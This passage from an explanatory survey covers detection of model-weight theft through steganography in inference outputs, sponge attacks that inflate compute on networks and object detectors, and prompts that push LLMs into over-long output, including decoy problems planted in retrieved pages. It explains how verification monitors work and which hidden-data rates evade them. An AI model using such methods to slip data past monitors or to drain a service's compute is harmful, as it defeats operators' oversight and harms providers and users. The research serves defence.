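An egress limit can't be zero, because the server has to send answers, but it can be lower if the answers are compressed. Greenblatt proposed putting copies of a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected data centre. The inner copy predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and the server sends only enough information to correct the prediction. The outer copy makes the same predictions and uses the corrections to reconstruct the answer. A token to which the weak model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to send, which is one bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9.

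Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this on real chatbot conversations. A general 7-billion-parameter model compressed the answers to 18% of their original size, and versions tuned to particular topics compressed them to 9%. In a separate test on competition mathematics, asking the strong model to rewrite its answers more concisely cut the compressed size roughly in half. If a provider could reduce its outgoing data tenfold, the 11.6-day theft in the first example would take nearly four months.

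Their most extreme method sends ten bits. A small model drafts an answer, asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and uses the replies to revise the draft. This corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's mistakes on easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems the strong model could solve.

Most of the benefit came from checking the draft, not from the strong model's ten bits. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23.3% of its mistakes with the strong model's help and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better answering its own questions. The strong model could also see the correct answer in these tests, which it couldn't in ordinary use. Conventional compression is therefore the more practical way to lower an egress limit.

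However, the two copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, or the outer one may reconstruct the wrong text. Even small rounding differences between machines can cause this error.

### Hiding data in the choice of tokens

Whatever limit the provider sets, the intruder can try to send the weights out in the model's answers using steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. If a sentence could continue equally well with any of k tokens, the choice between them can carry up to log₂ k bits, so two suitable tokens allow one bit and eight allow three. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would carry almost 17 bits per token, but the result would be gibberish.

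Gibberish is easy to detect by flagging text that a language model rates as improbable, as Karvonen (2024) proposes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. But a careful intruder would encode the data by choosing only among likely tokens. Since models normally pick tokens with some randomness, the provider can't tell from the text alone whether a particular word was chosen to encode data or picked by chance.

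### Checking answers by recomputing them

Inference verification removes most of this cover by making the randomness repeatable. A seed is a number from which software generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. Once the provider fixes the seed, the model's logits determine which token the software should pick. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that this leaves the server almost no freedom to choose a different token.

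Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a system in which a gateway outside the inference server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the model version. A trusted verification server then checks a random sample of the answers, and the intruder must not know which ones it will check. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them.

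The verification server runs the prompt and the logged answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, as in prefill. This gives the logits at every position and is typically three to ten times faster per token than generating the answer again. It also keeps one mismatched token from affecting the rest of the comparison, because the model predicts each token from the logged tokens before it.

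A common method for finding the token that the seed prescribes is to add a number generated from the seed to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose the totals are 2.40 for "so", 2.39 for "therefore" and 0.60 for "hence". The seed then prescribes "so". If the inference server sent "therefore" instead, a tiny rounding difference could explain it, but rounding would be an implausible explanation for "hence".

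Such differences occur because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different result. The order may depend on how many other requests are in the batch. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs on a GPU gave a different answer with the same seed and input. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and found that the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they examined. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, the figure was 0.2%.

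The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, given rounding differences. It labels a token safe if this probability is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it labels the token suspicious if the token was among the model's highest-scoring ones before the random numbers were added, and dangerous otherwise. The security team can investigate the server, slow its traffic or regenerate the answer.

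A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a server ran the right computation without a trusted machine repeating it, but such proofs are still far too slow for ordinary use. In *Seal, Then Sample*, producing and checking a proof for one run of Llama-2-70B took 13.9 hours, even though the proof covered only a sample of the computation.

### How much verification slows a thief

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Instead of simulating one particular attack, they calculated the most information that any intruder could send within the verifier's rules. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of what a completely free choice of tokens could carry, or roughly 0.09 bits per token. The verifier wrongly marked 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. (The paper's abstract omits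 the percent sign, which would make the rate 1%.)

A cap of 0.5% makes theft 200 times slower, so a transfer that would have taken two days takes over a year. But that figure is relative to an intruder who sends gibberish, which a simpler filter could catch. Brown and colleagues estimate that an intruder could hide up to five bits in each word of normal text. Relative to that method, the cap makes theft closer to 40 times slower.

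The cap may be too high for another reason, because a real intruder would struggle to use every bit it allows. But the researchers measured it on ordinary prompts, and an intruder could look for prompts that produce more near-ties between tokens, which leave more room to hide data.

The guarantee also depends on complete logs, a secure verification server, and seeds that the intruder cannot choose. An intruder who could choose the seeds could try many of them until a correct answer happened to contain the desired bits, and the verifier would find nothing wrong.

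Verification can also reveal software bugs or a change to a model's numerical precision, which gives providers a reason to adopt it even if they think weight theft is unlikely.

### Monitoring without mounting false alarms

As with distillation classifiers, a low false-positive rate still produces false flags. At 0.01% per token, the verifier would wrongly flag about seven tokens in 250 answers of 280 tokens each. If the provider treated every flag as a break-in, it would soon raise a false alarm. If it waited for more flags, it would have to decide how many indicate a break-in.

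Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) offer such a rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. A test is anytime-valid if the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a fixed level, no matter how long it runs or how often someone checks the result. They set this level at 1%.

Their test looks for answers in which the server sent the wrong token even though the prescribed one had won by a wide margin. Honest rounding seldom causes this. They first measured how often it happened on a clean server and calculated a cautious upper estimate, q. During monitoring, the evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

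1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The test chooses λ, which controls how strongly it reacts, before seeing the answer.

If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, while an answer without one halves it. When honest traffic produces mismatches in exactly one answer in ten, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. It therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the level that triggers the alarm. The other half of the 1% allows for an error in estimating q. The full test averages the evidence over seven different margins, because the researchers can't know in advance which one will reveal an intruder.

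The method was tested on four open models. Against an intruder who couldn't see the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the alarm typically went off after 6 to 14 answers. The method caught every simulated attack and raised no false alarms.

An intruder who knows the seed can hide data only at near-ties, where a wrong token looks like a rounding error, and this makes the attack much harder to detect. The table shows how many of these attacks the test caught within 250 answers at three levels of hidden data.

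| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which had more wide-margin mismatches even when the server was honest, making the intruder harder to detect. This may be because a small rounding difference can send a token to different blocks of weights and so have a larger effect, but four models are too few to confirm this.

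For comparison, the researchers used the 2025 classifier to build an alarm that went off at the first token marked dangerous. It raised a false alarm on nearly every stream of honest answers, yet missed every attack by the intruder without the seed. That intruder used only high-ranking tokens, which the classifier marks at worst as suspicious, not dangerous. The 2025 paper left providers to decide how to combine flags, so this result rules out only one simple way of doing so. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

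The new test's guarantee also holds only if the provider calibrates it while the server is known to be clean, and recalibrates it if the hardware, software or mix of prompts changes. The simulated streams all reused the same 250 test answers in different combinations, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary between deployments.

### Small secrets and other ways out

The attacks that the test misses are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, Brown and colleagues' 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, would together extract about five megabytes a day. Even after 16-fold compression, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 30 years.

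At the same rate, a small secret would get out quickly. A 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length in this test, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B the alarm did not go off for any of the 250 answers. Passwords and customers' private prompts are also small enough to steal this way.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then needs to steal only the key from the main system. Egress limits on the inference servers would not prevent this, so the provider has to protect its backups and keep their keys off those servers.

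Data can also leave through channels that the verifier doesn't check. An intruder could encode bits in the timing of replies, or use developers' tools to transfer files. Both verification studies tested only text, although images, audio and video can carry far more hidden data. Greenblatt notes that an intruder may not need to take the weights. Someone who controls the servers could run the model there without monitoring, and would only need to send out the results.

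## Inputs that make each pass through a network cost more

An attacker can disrupt a service by wasting its computing power. Two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work, so the attacker doesn't always need to send more requests or longer ones. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, showed how to search for the inputs that require the most work. They named these inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy.

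### Zeros and tokens

Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zeros. Multiplying a weight by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips save energy by skipping the multiplication. How much they save depends on the activation density, the share of neurons' outputs (activations) that are not zero. An input that activates more neurons lets the chip skip fewer multiplications, so the chip uses more energy.

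With text, the amount of computation also depends on the number of tokens, and unfamiliar strings split into more tokens than common words do. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and one typing error raises the count to seven. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" also has 16 characters but becomes 16 tokens, four times as many as the correctly spelled word.

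### Searching for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by selection and random change. It starts with random sentences or images and scores each one by the time or energy the model needs to process it. The tenth that need the most become the parents of the next pool. For text, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, then changes some words at random. An attacker who can only send queries and time the replies can run this search. With access to the model, the researchers could instead estimate the number of operations each input requires.

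For images, an attacker who has the weights can also use a gradient method, which calculates how to change the pixels to increase the activations in every layer at once. The researchers didn't use it for text, because characters can't change by tiny amounts.

They measured energy on an Intel server processor, an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti GPU and a simulated chip that skips zeros. The table shows GPU results for language models as multiples of those for natural text of the same length. The search ran for 1,000 rounds with a pool of 1,000 inputs.

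| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Resolving pronouns | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

Even without any search, random text took a lot of computation, mainly because it splits into many tokens. Most of the thirtyfold increase in translation must come from longer translations, which take another pass for every extra token. Splitting adds too little, since 15 characters can hardly become more than 15 tokens. The search had found inputs that lengthen the output, an effect that later attacks on language models target directly.

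The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, using only its response times to guide the search. They ran the attack four times, each time evolving 500 inputs of 50 characters over 50 rounds, which took about 25,000 queries per run. The slowest inputs took up to 6 seconds, compared with 1 millisecond for natural text. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, so output length again explains much of the delay.

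The 6,000-fold ratio depends on a very short baseline. The researchers suspected that Azure was caching results, because inputs that had been slow became fast later in the attack. If results for some of the natural text were also cached, the ratio exaggerates the difference in computing work. A six-second delay from 50 characters was still a weakness, and the researchers reported it to Microsoft.

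### Why images cost little more

Sponge images increased the energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3% on the simulated chip. On the GPU, the difference was too small to observe reliably.

Image classifiers usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and process it in one pass, so an attacker can't add tokens or lengthen the output. The attacker can only try to increase activation density, which has little effect. When running ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on natural images, the simulated chip used 87.1% of the energy it would have used without skipping zeros. An image that left no zeros to skip would therefore raise energy use by only about 15% (1/0.871 − 1). The attacks fell well short of that, partly because changes to the pixels have less influence on the later layers.

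An attacker can find these images without a long search. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that sponge images tend to have large areas of flat colour. An image classifier applies small filters that each respond to a pattern, such as an edge. A flat area contains no patterns, so the filters' outputs cluster around zero. Batch normalization then rescales and shifts these outputs by amounts fixed during training, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros.

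These two steps set every output below some threshold to zero. Müller and Quiring found that this threshold is more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.2. If a flat image produces outputs between −0.1 and 0.1, none of them become zero. If a detailed image produces outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, 45% do.

On ResNet-18, the average density after ReLU was 0.592 for ordinary photographs, 0.672 for images from the gradient method and 0.710 for nearly uniform images. The gradient method took 27.5 minutes per image, while uniform images took almost no time to make. The older methods did slightly better on some other models. An attacker could avoid suspicion by using real photographs, since the 100 densest in a standard dataset averaged 0.680. But Müller and Quiring measured density, not energy, and this attack can at most cancel the small savings from skipping zeros.

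*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, in which an attacker who controls part of a model's training rewards non-zero activations, so that every ordinary input takes more energy to process. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack increased energy use by up to about 57% on a simulated chip, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of normal.

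### Object detectors and duplicate boxes

An object detector draws a box around each car, person or other object in an image. In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues first tried an ordinary sponge attack on YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The attack failed because most of the network's activations were already non-zero, so they attacked the step that follows the network instead.

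YOLO proposes thousands of candidate boxes and discards those with low confidence scores. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards any box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. If none of the n boxes entering this step overlap, every box is compared with every other, which takes the maximum of n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

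Shapira and colleagues computed a single pattern to add to every frame of a video. The pattern raises the scores of boxes that YOLO would normally discard and makes the boxes smaller, so fewer overlap. They could also adjust it to keep YOLO detecting real objects, which makes the attack harder to notice.

| Pattern | Candidate boxes | Time to remove duplicates | Real objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
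| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Aggressive | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

In a test on driving videos, the aggressive pattern increased the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about half a metre during the added delay. The larger problem is that a 40-frame-per-second camera would supply frames faster than the detector could process them, so the system would have to skip frames or fall further and further behind. With this pattern, the detector also missed most real objects, which may well be more dangerous than the delay.

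Delays can grow in later parts of a vehicle's software. A tracker follows objects from frame to frame by comparing new detections with those it is already tracking, so false objects can accumulate. Gu and colleagues' SlowTrack attack increased the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 on a small Nvidia computer, and tracking time rose from 3 to 140 milliseconds. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

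These attacks altered the digital images, which an outsider can't easily do in a moving car. Researchers have also projected patterns into the scene, and Gu and colleagues report that one such attack caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds. Attackers can also exploit the sensor data that cars share. The attack in *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) delayed processing on a real vehicle testbed by more than 3 seconds per frame. At 50 km/h, a car travels over 40 metres in that time.

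### What still works

Attacks on activation density have little effect on ordinary GPU servers. Gu and colleagues explain that standard GPU software generally doesn't skip zeros that appear at random among the activations, so reducing the number of zeros doesn't add work. Some Nvidia GPUs can speed up calculations when two of every four weights are zero, but an attacker's input can't remove that speedup because it doesn't change the weights. Large language models also tend to use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and rarely produce exact zeros.

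Gu and colleagues report that *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) could not reproduce the original results on image classifiers and found an energy increase of at most about 3%. The paper's own attack edits a trained model's parameters directly and raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%.

The threat is greater for battery-powered devices whose chips save energy when neurons are inactive. Spiking neural networks communicate through brief pulses, each of which uses energy. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes inputs that trigger more pulses. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, individually tailored inputs increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged. A single pattern applied to all inputs increased it by only 1.09 to 1.24 times. The energy figures are estimates, not measurements on a chip.

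Attackers can also target networks that vary the amount of computation by input. Some of these networks stop early once their confidence in an answer is high enough. An attack called DeepSloth removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early by keeping that confidence low. In mixture-of-experts language models, an attack called Misrouter sends too many tokens to the same blocks of weights. Gu and colleagues report that this made replies two to four times slower.

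Splitting text into more tokens still costs the provider something. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of sponge attack doesn't work on today's usual language models, which lack the cross-attention that older translation models used to relate their output to the input. But the paper also notes that longer prompts, measured in tokens, take more computation to read, and this applies whenever a tokenizer splits strange text badly. At four characters per token, 10,000 characters of ordinary text become 2,500 tokens, while a string that splits into single characters becomes 10,000. A provider that charges by the token is paid for the extra tokens, but an application that limits only characters, or charges users a flat fee, remains exposed.

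For object detectors, newer tests are much less alarming than the original results. *Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, re-examined four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and patterns meant to work on any image failed when made on one set of driving images and tested on another. Newer YOLO versions also pass fewer candidate boxes to the step that removes duplicates, at most 8,000 for YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5. From timings with artificial boxes, Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that no attack could produce enough candidates to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a GPU removes the duplicates. On a CPU, however, YOLOv5 could still take 2 seconds.

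The question in the paper's title is whether these attacks are "just fantasy", and the abstract concludes that, in their current form, they are. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the tests covered only one family of detectors and left out DetStorm, a physical attack with no public code.

Some recent detectors have no duplicate-removal step, but an attacker can still flood the tracker. Gu and colleagues describe TrackFlood, an attack that did this without changing the detectors' speed. With faint changes to the images, it slowed one complete system by 9% to 47% and caused no missed deadlines. Much stronger changes slowed another system as much as 13.5-fold and made it miss every deadline.

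Developers can also train detectors to resist false boxes. Training on attacked images raised detection speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small Nvidia computer (Wang 2025, *Can't Slow Me Down*).

### A cut-off based on normal inputs

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed limiting the time or energy that each input can use. The developer sets the limit before deploying the model, based on measurements of what normal inputs need. If an input exceeds the limit, the system stops processing it and returns an error. The system can therefore limit the damage from any one input without having to recognise it as an attack.

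The main difficulty is choosing the limit. If the developer sets it so that 99% of normal inputs pass, one legitimate request in a hundred fails. A higher limit rejects fewer legitimate requests but lets an attacker use more computing power before the system stops each request. A time or energy limit set on one machine may also be wrong for another. In some of Shumailov and colleagues' tests, time and energy varied by up to a factor of ten between two similarly configured servers. Limiting the number of tokens or candidate boxes avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on the machine.

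An error message may be acceptable from a translation service, but a car has to detect what is in front of it. Shapira and colleagues point out that interrupting a slow detector achieves the attacker's goal of making the system unresponsive. Shumailov and colleagues agree that a cut-off isn't enough for such systems. They recommend designing for the worst case and, if necessary, adding a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane while alerting the driver.

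Limiting the number of boxes has a similar drawback, because the system may discard real objects in a crowded street. The limit must also apply before the computationally heavy step. Monteuuis and colleagues cut the number of final detections from as many as 300 to between 6 and 8 by lowering a setting in the YOLO software. Gu and colleagues object that this setting takes effect only after the software has removed duplicates, so it does not reduce the work of removing them. The setting does reduce the number of new objects that reach the tracker in each frame, but false objects from earlier frames can still accumulate there.

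## Prompts that make a language model write too much

The main way to make a request to a modern language model expensive is to make the reply longer. Each token of the reply takes another pass through the model, so a 20-token prompt that produces a long reply can cause thousands of passes. Longer output also caused most of the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' translation attacks.

A reply ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches the length cap. Ignoring the cap, if the stop token had the same probability p at every step, the average reply would be 1/p tokens long. A probability of 0.002 would give 500 tokens, and 0.0002 would give 5,000. In practice, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises when the answer seems complete. An attacker can lower this probability directly or set a task that needs a very long answer.

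The survey by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes two results. In overthinking, the model stays on the task but writes far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, it strays from the task and often repeats itself. Once a passage has repeated, the model becomes more likely to repeat it again, so an attacker may only need to start the loop.

### Keeping the stop token unlikely

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the text that follows. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an early attack that optimised a prompt to make LLaMA-2's chat model begin its reply with a greeting repeated 24 times. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. The attack depends on the model starting with that exact repetition, and the repetition is easy to spot.

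Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, targeted the stop token itself. Their method looks for a text x, made up of a prompt and a stand-in for the reply, that minimises

Σ P(stop | x₁ … xᵢ) + λM(x)

The first term adds up the probability of the stop token at every position, because the attacker can't predict where the model would stop. The second term, M(x), is small when the model would have predicted each token of x from the ones before it. Without this term, the search might find a text that has low stop-token probabilities but that the model would never write. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers set it to 1.

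Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the software represents each position as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. It adjusts the weights for up to 300 steps, then takes the most heavily weighted token at each of the first 32 positions. The resulting prompt usually looks like gibberish.

Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the average combined length of the prompt and reply, in tokens, for five of them.

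| Model | Length limit | Ordinary prompts | Plain request for a longer answer | Engorgio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,005 | 2,019 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,024 | 611 | 737 | 983 |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 173 | 3,952 |
| Koala | 1,024 | 358 | 436 | 1,024 |
| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 252 | 789 |

The paper reports outputs 2 to 13 times longer than normal, but the increase depends heavily on the output limit. Samantha's output grew about 13-fold with a limit of 4,096 tokens but only fourfold with a limit of 1,024.

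The attack is also sensitive to temperature. On StableLM, a chat model, the average output length fell from 1,022 tokens at a temperature of 0.1 to 514 at 0.7. Putting a plain request for a long answer in front of the optimised tokens raised the average to 885.

### Searching with queries alone

Customers of a commercial model don't have its weights, but they can count the tokens in its replies. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoDoS, an attack that produces readable prompts. A language model breaks a broad question into many sub-questions that don't overlap, then divides those further. The final prompt asks for detailed answers to all of them. A second model adjusts the prompt's other instructions after each trial, until the target answers over 95% of the sub-questions or reaches its output limit. The prompt also includes a modest word count, which makes the request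 look harmless to the safety-trained target, but other instructions override the word count.

AutoDoS drove models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families to their output limits, which were 16,384 tokens for the GPT models and 8,192 for the others. These replies were more than seven times as long as normal ones. The 250-fold increase in the paper's abstract is in delays on a simulated server. Most prompts also worked on models they weren't made for, but some failed. One prepared with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got only 10 tokens out of GPT-4o mini.

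ThinkTrap, by Li and colleagues, searches for short prompts that need not make sense. Inside a model, each token is represented by an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens then has 81,920 numbers, too many to search by trial and error. ThinkTrap instead varies a list z of only 20 numbers, which a fixed random matrix A expands to full size:

E = Az

The software replaces each embedding in E with the nearest token in an open model's vocabulary and sends the resulting text to the target. It tries a batch of values of z, keeps those that produced the longest replies, and draws the next batch from the region around them.

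Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with replies capped at 4,096 tokens. For four of them, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt whose reply reached the cap. For the other four, the search took up to 100,000 tokens. The paper's examples cost between $0.02 and $0.44. At the cap, the model writes about 200 tokens for each token of the prompt.

A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two full-length replies, or about 30 replies of 300 tokens each. A search can't learn much from so few trials, so long replies must have been easy to provoke on those four models. The prompts didn't transfer well between models, however. Those made for a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models, but often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. Li and colleagues infer that fine-tuning introduced the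 weakness.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares attack prompts with random text. Its first attack, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven tokens, all English words, by rewarding long replies and penalising early stop tokens. The table gives the average reply length as a multiple of the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle. The researchers capped replies at four times the window.

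| Prompts | Phi-3-mini | LLaMA-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Three to seven random words | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| EOGen | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Random words did as well as EOGen on DeepSeek-Coder and nearly as well on LLaMA-2, although Manu and colleagues write that EOGen beat every baseline on all three models. DeepSeek-Coder and LLaMA-2 are base models, which have not been trained as assistants. They continue whatever text they receive, and a few unconnected words give them no natural place to stop.

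Their second attack, RL-GOAL, did much better. It trains a small network to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens, using LLaMA-2-7B's reply lengths as the reward. The average reply rose from 0.36 to 2.04 context windows on that model and from 0.66 to 2.70 (about 11,000 tokens) on Phi-3. On a larger LLaMA-2 model with chat training, the average reached only 0.50. Training the network requires many long replies from the target, which an attacker would have to pay for on a commercial service.

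### What a plain request can do

An attacker could also ask for a long answer, but this didn't seem to work well in 2024. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models given 125 such requests either refused or wrote replies of limited length.

Newer models more readily comply with requests for very long output. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine kinds of plain request on nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some requests set an enormous word count or number of items. Others asked for the full text of a public-domain book, an endless story, or a long series of numbers written out in words. The researchers ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on every model and capped replies at 5,000 tokens.

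All nine models wrote much more than they did in ordinary conversations. Requests for an explicit length and requests that use many tokens for little text, such as the written-out numbers, hit the cap most often. GPT-5 declined 10% of the requests for an explicit length, while Gemma-2-9B declined 78%. A refusal didn't always keep the output short, because some models wrote that the task was too long and then produced thousands of tokens anyway.

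Feiglin and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to be concise. It shortened most of the long replies but did little against requests that use many tokens for little text. It also made some answers to ordinary questions worse. Gemini's average answer shrank from 647 tokens to 51, and the share that fully answered the question fell from 93% to 55%. GPT-5's answers became about 30% shorter without any loss of quality.

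*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on the same 50 ordinary questions, which shows how much optimisation adds. The results serve as a baseline for the paper's own attack, described later in this section. "Verbose" is a fixed instruction to write at length. EffiChecker alters individual words or characters, GCG swaps prompt tokens using the model's gradients, and LoopLLM searches for prompts that start a repetitive loop. The last column shows how often a perplexity filter, which detects improbable text, flagged the prompt.

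| Method | Tokens written | Time | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1.00× | 1.00× | 4% |
| Verbose | 2.73× | 1.69× | 0% |
| EffiChecker | 2.39× | 2.10× | 56% |
| GCG | 2.09× | 1.86× | 92% |
| LoopLLM | 2.84× | 2.18× | 24% |
| Engorgio | 0.81× | 0.71× | 100% |

The plain instruction produced almost as many tokens as the best optimised attack, though LoopLLM used more server time. Engorgio shortened the replies, but it ran under a different length limit from the others. The test used only 50 questions, so small differences in the results mean little.

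Optimising a prompt seems to matter most for models that don't write at length when asked. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a plain request made Samantha's replies shorter, while Engorgio made them almost as long as the limit allowed. Current assistants usually write at length when asked, so an attacker gains less from optimising a prompt and may make it more conspicuous. Dong and colleagues argue that a perplexity filter would also block too many legitimate users, because their prompts vary widely. Nor can a filter stop a plain request, which looks like something a real customer might send.

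### Prolonging the reasoning

An attacker can also raise the cost of running a reasoning model by making it generate more reasoning before it answers, because the length of that reasoning is not fixed in advance. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) added ten optimised tokens to the end of mathematics problems. The researchers had the weights of two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

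Their method minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L₁ + 50L₂ + L₃

L₁ makes the model more likely to write a long solution that the researchers prepared. It counts only the 1% of tokens that depend most on the prompt, since the model would write most of the others anyway. L₂ makes the model more likely to write words that often start a new line of thought, such as "Wait". L₃ makes the model less likely to write the tokens that end its reasoning and its answer.

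| Model, on GSM8K school mathematics | Reasoning tokens | All output tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, normal | 574 | 839 | 70% |
| Llama-8B, attacked | 1,914 | 2,074 | 92% |
| Qwen-7B, normal | 169 | 479 | 82% |
| Qwen-7B, attacked | 1,531 | 1,724 | 88% |

The paper's headline figure, a three- to ninefold increase, covers only the reasoning. Qwen's total output grew only 3.6-fold because its final answers became shorter. The models solved more of these problems, so some of the extra reasoning was useful. On a second set of problems, accuracy changed by only two percentage points.

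Each suffix took 1,000 optimisation steps, and each step processed a target text of up to 3,000 tokens. That takes far more computation than generating the 1,200 to 1,400 extra tokens the suffix causes, so an attacker would have to reuse a suffix many times to use more of the service's computation than their own. The researchers also report that the suffixes prolonged reasoning in larger models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights they didn't use.

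An attacker can make a model write more without optimisation by encoding parts of the question. Feiglin and colleagues describe ExtendAttack, which replaces characters in the prompt with their numerical codes, written in several number bases. The model has to decode them before it can start on the question.

### Decoy problems in retrieved pages

Many applications let a model read external web pages, documents or code. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by planting a decoy problem in such a source. When a user asks an ordinary question and the application retrieves the source, the model works through the decoy before it answers.

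Easier problems can make better decoys than hard ones. Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used on different tasks. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 on average, while Sudoku puzzles took 21,080. They suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because they return to an earlier step each time they find an error. Both averages are well above the 4,096 tokens at which ThinkTrap's tests cut off a reply, so reaching that cap isn't remarkable for a reasoning model.

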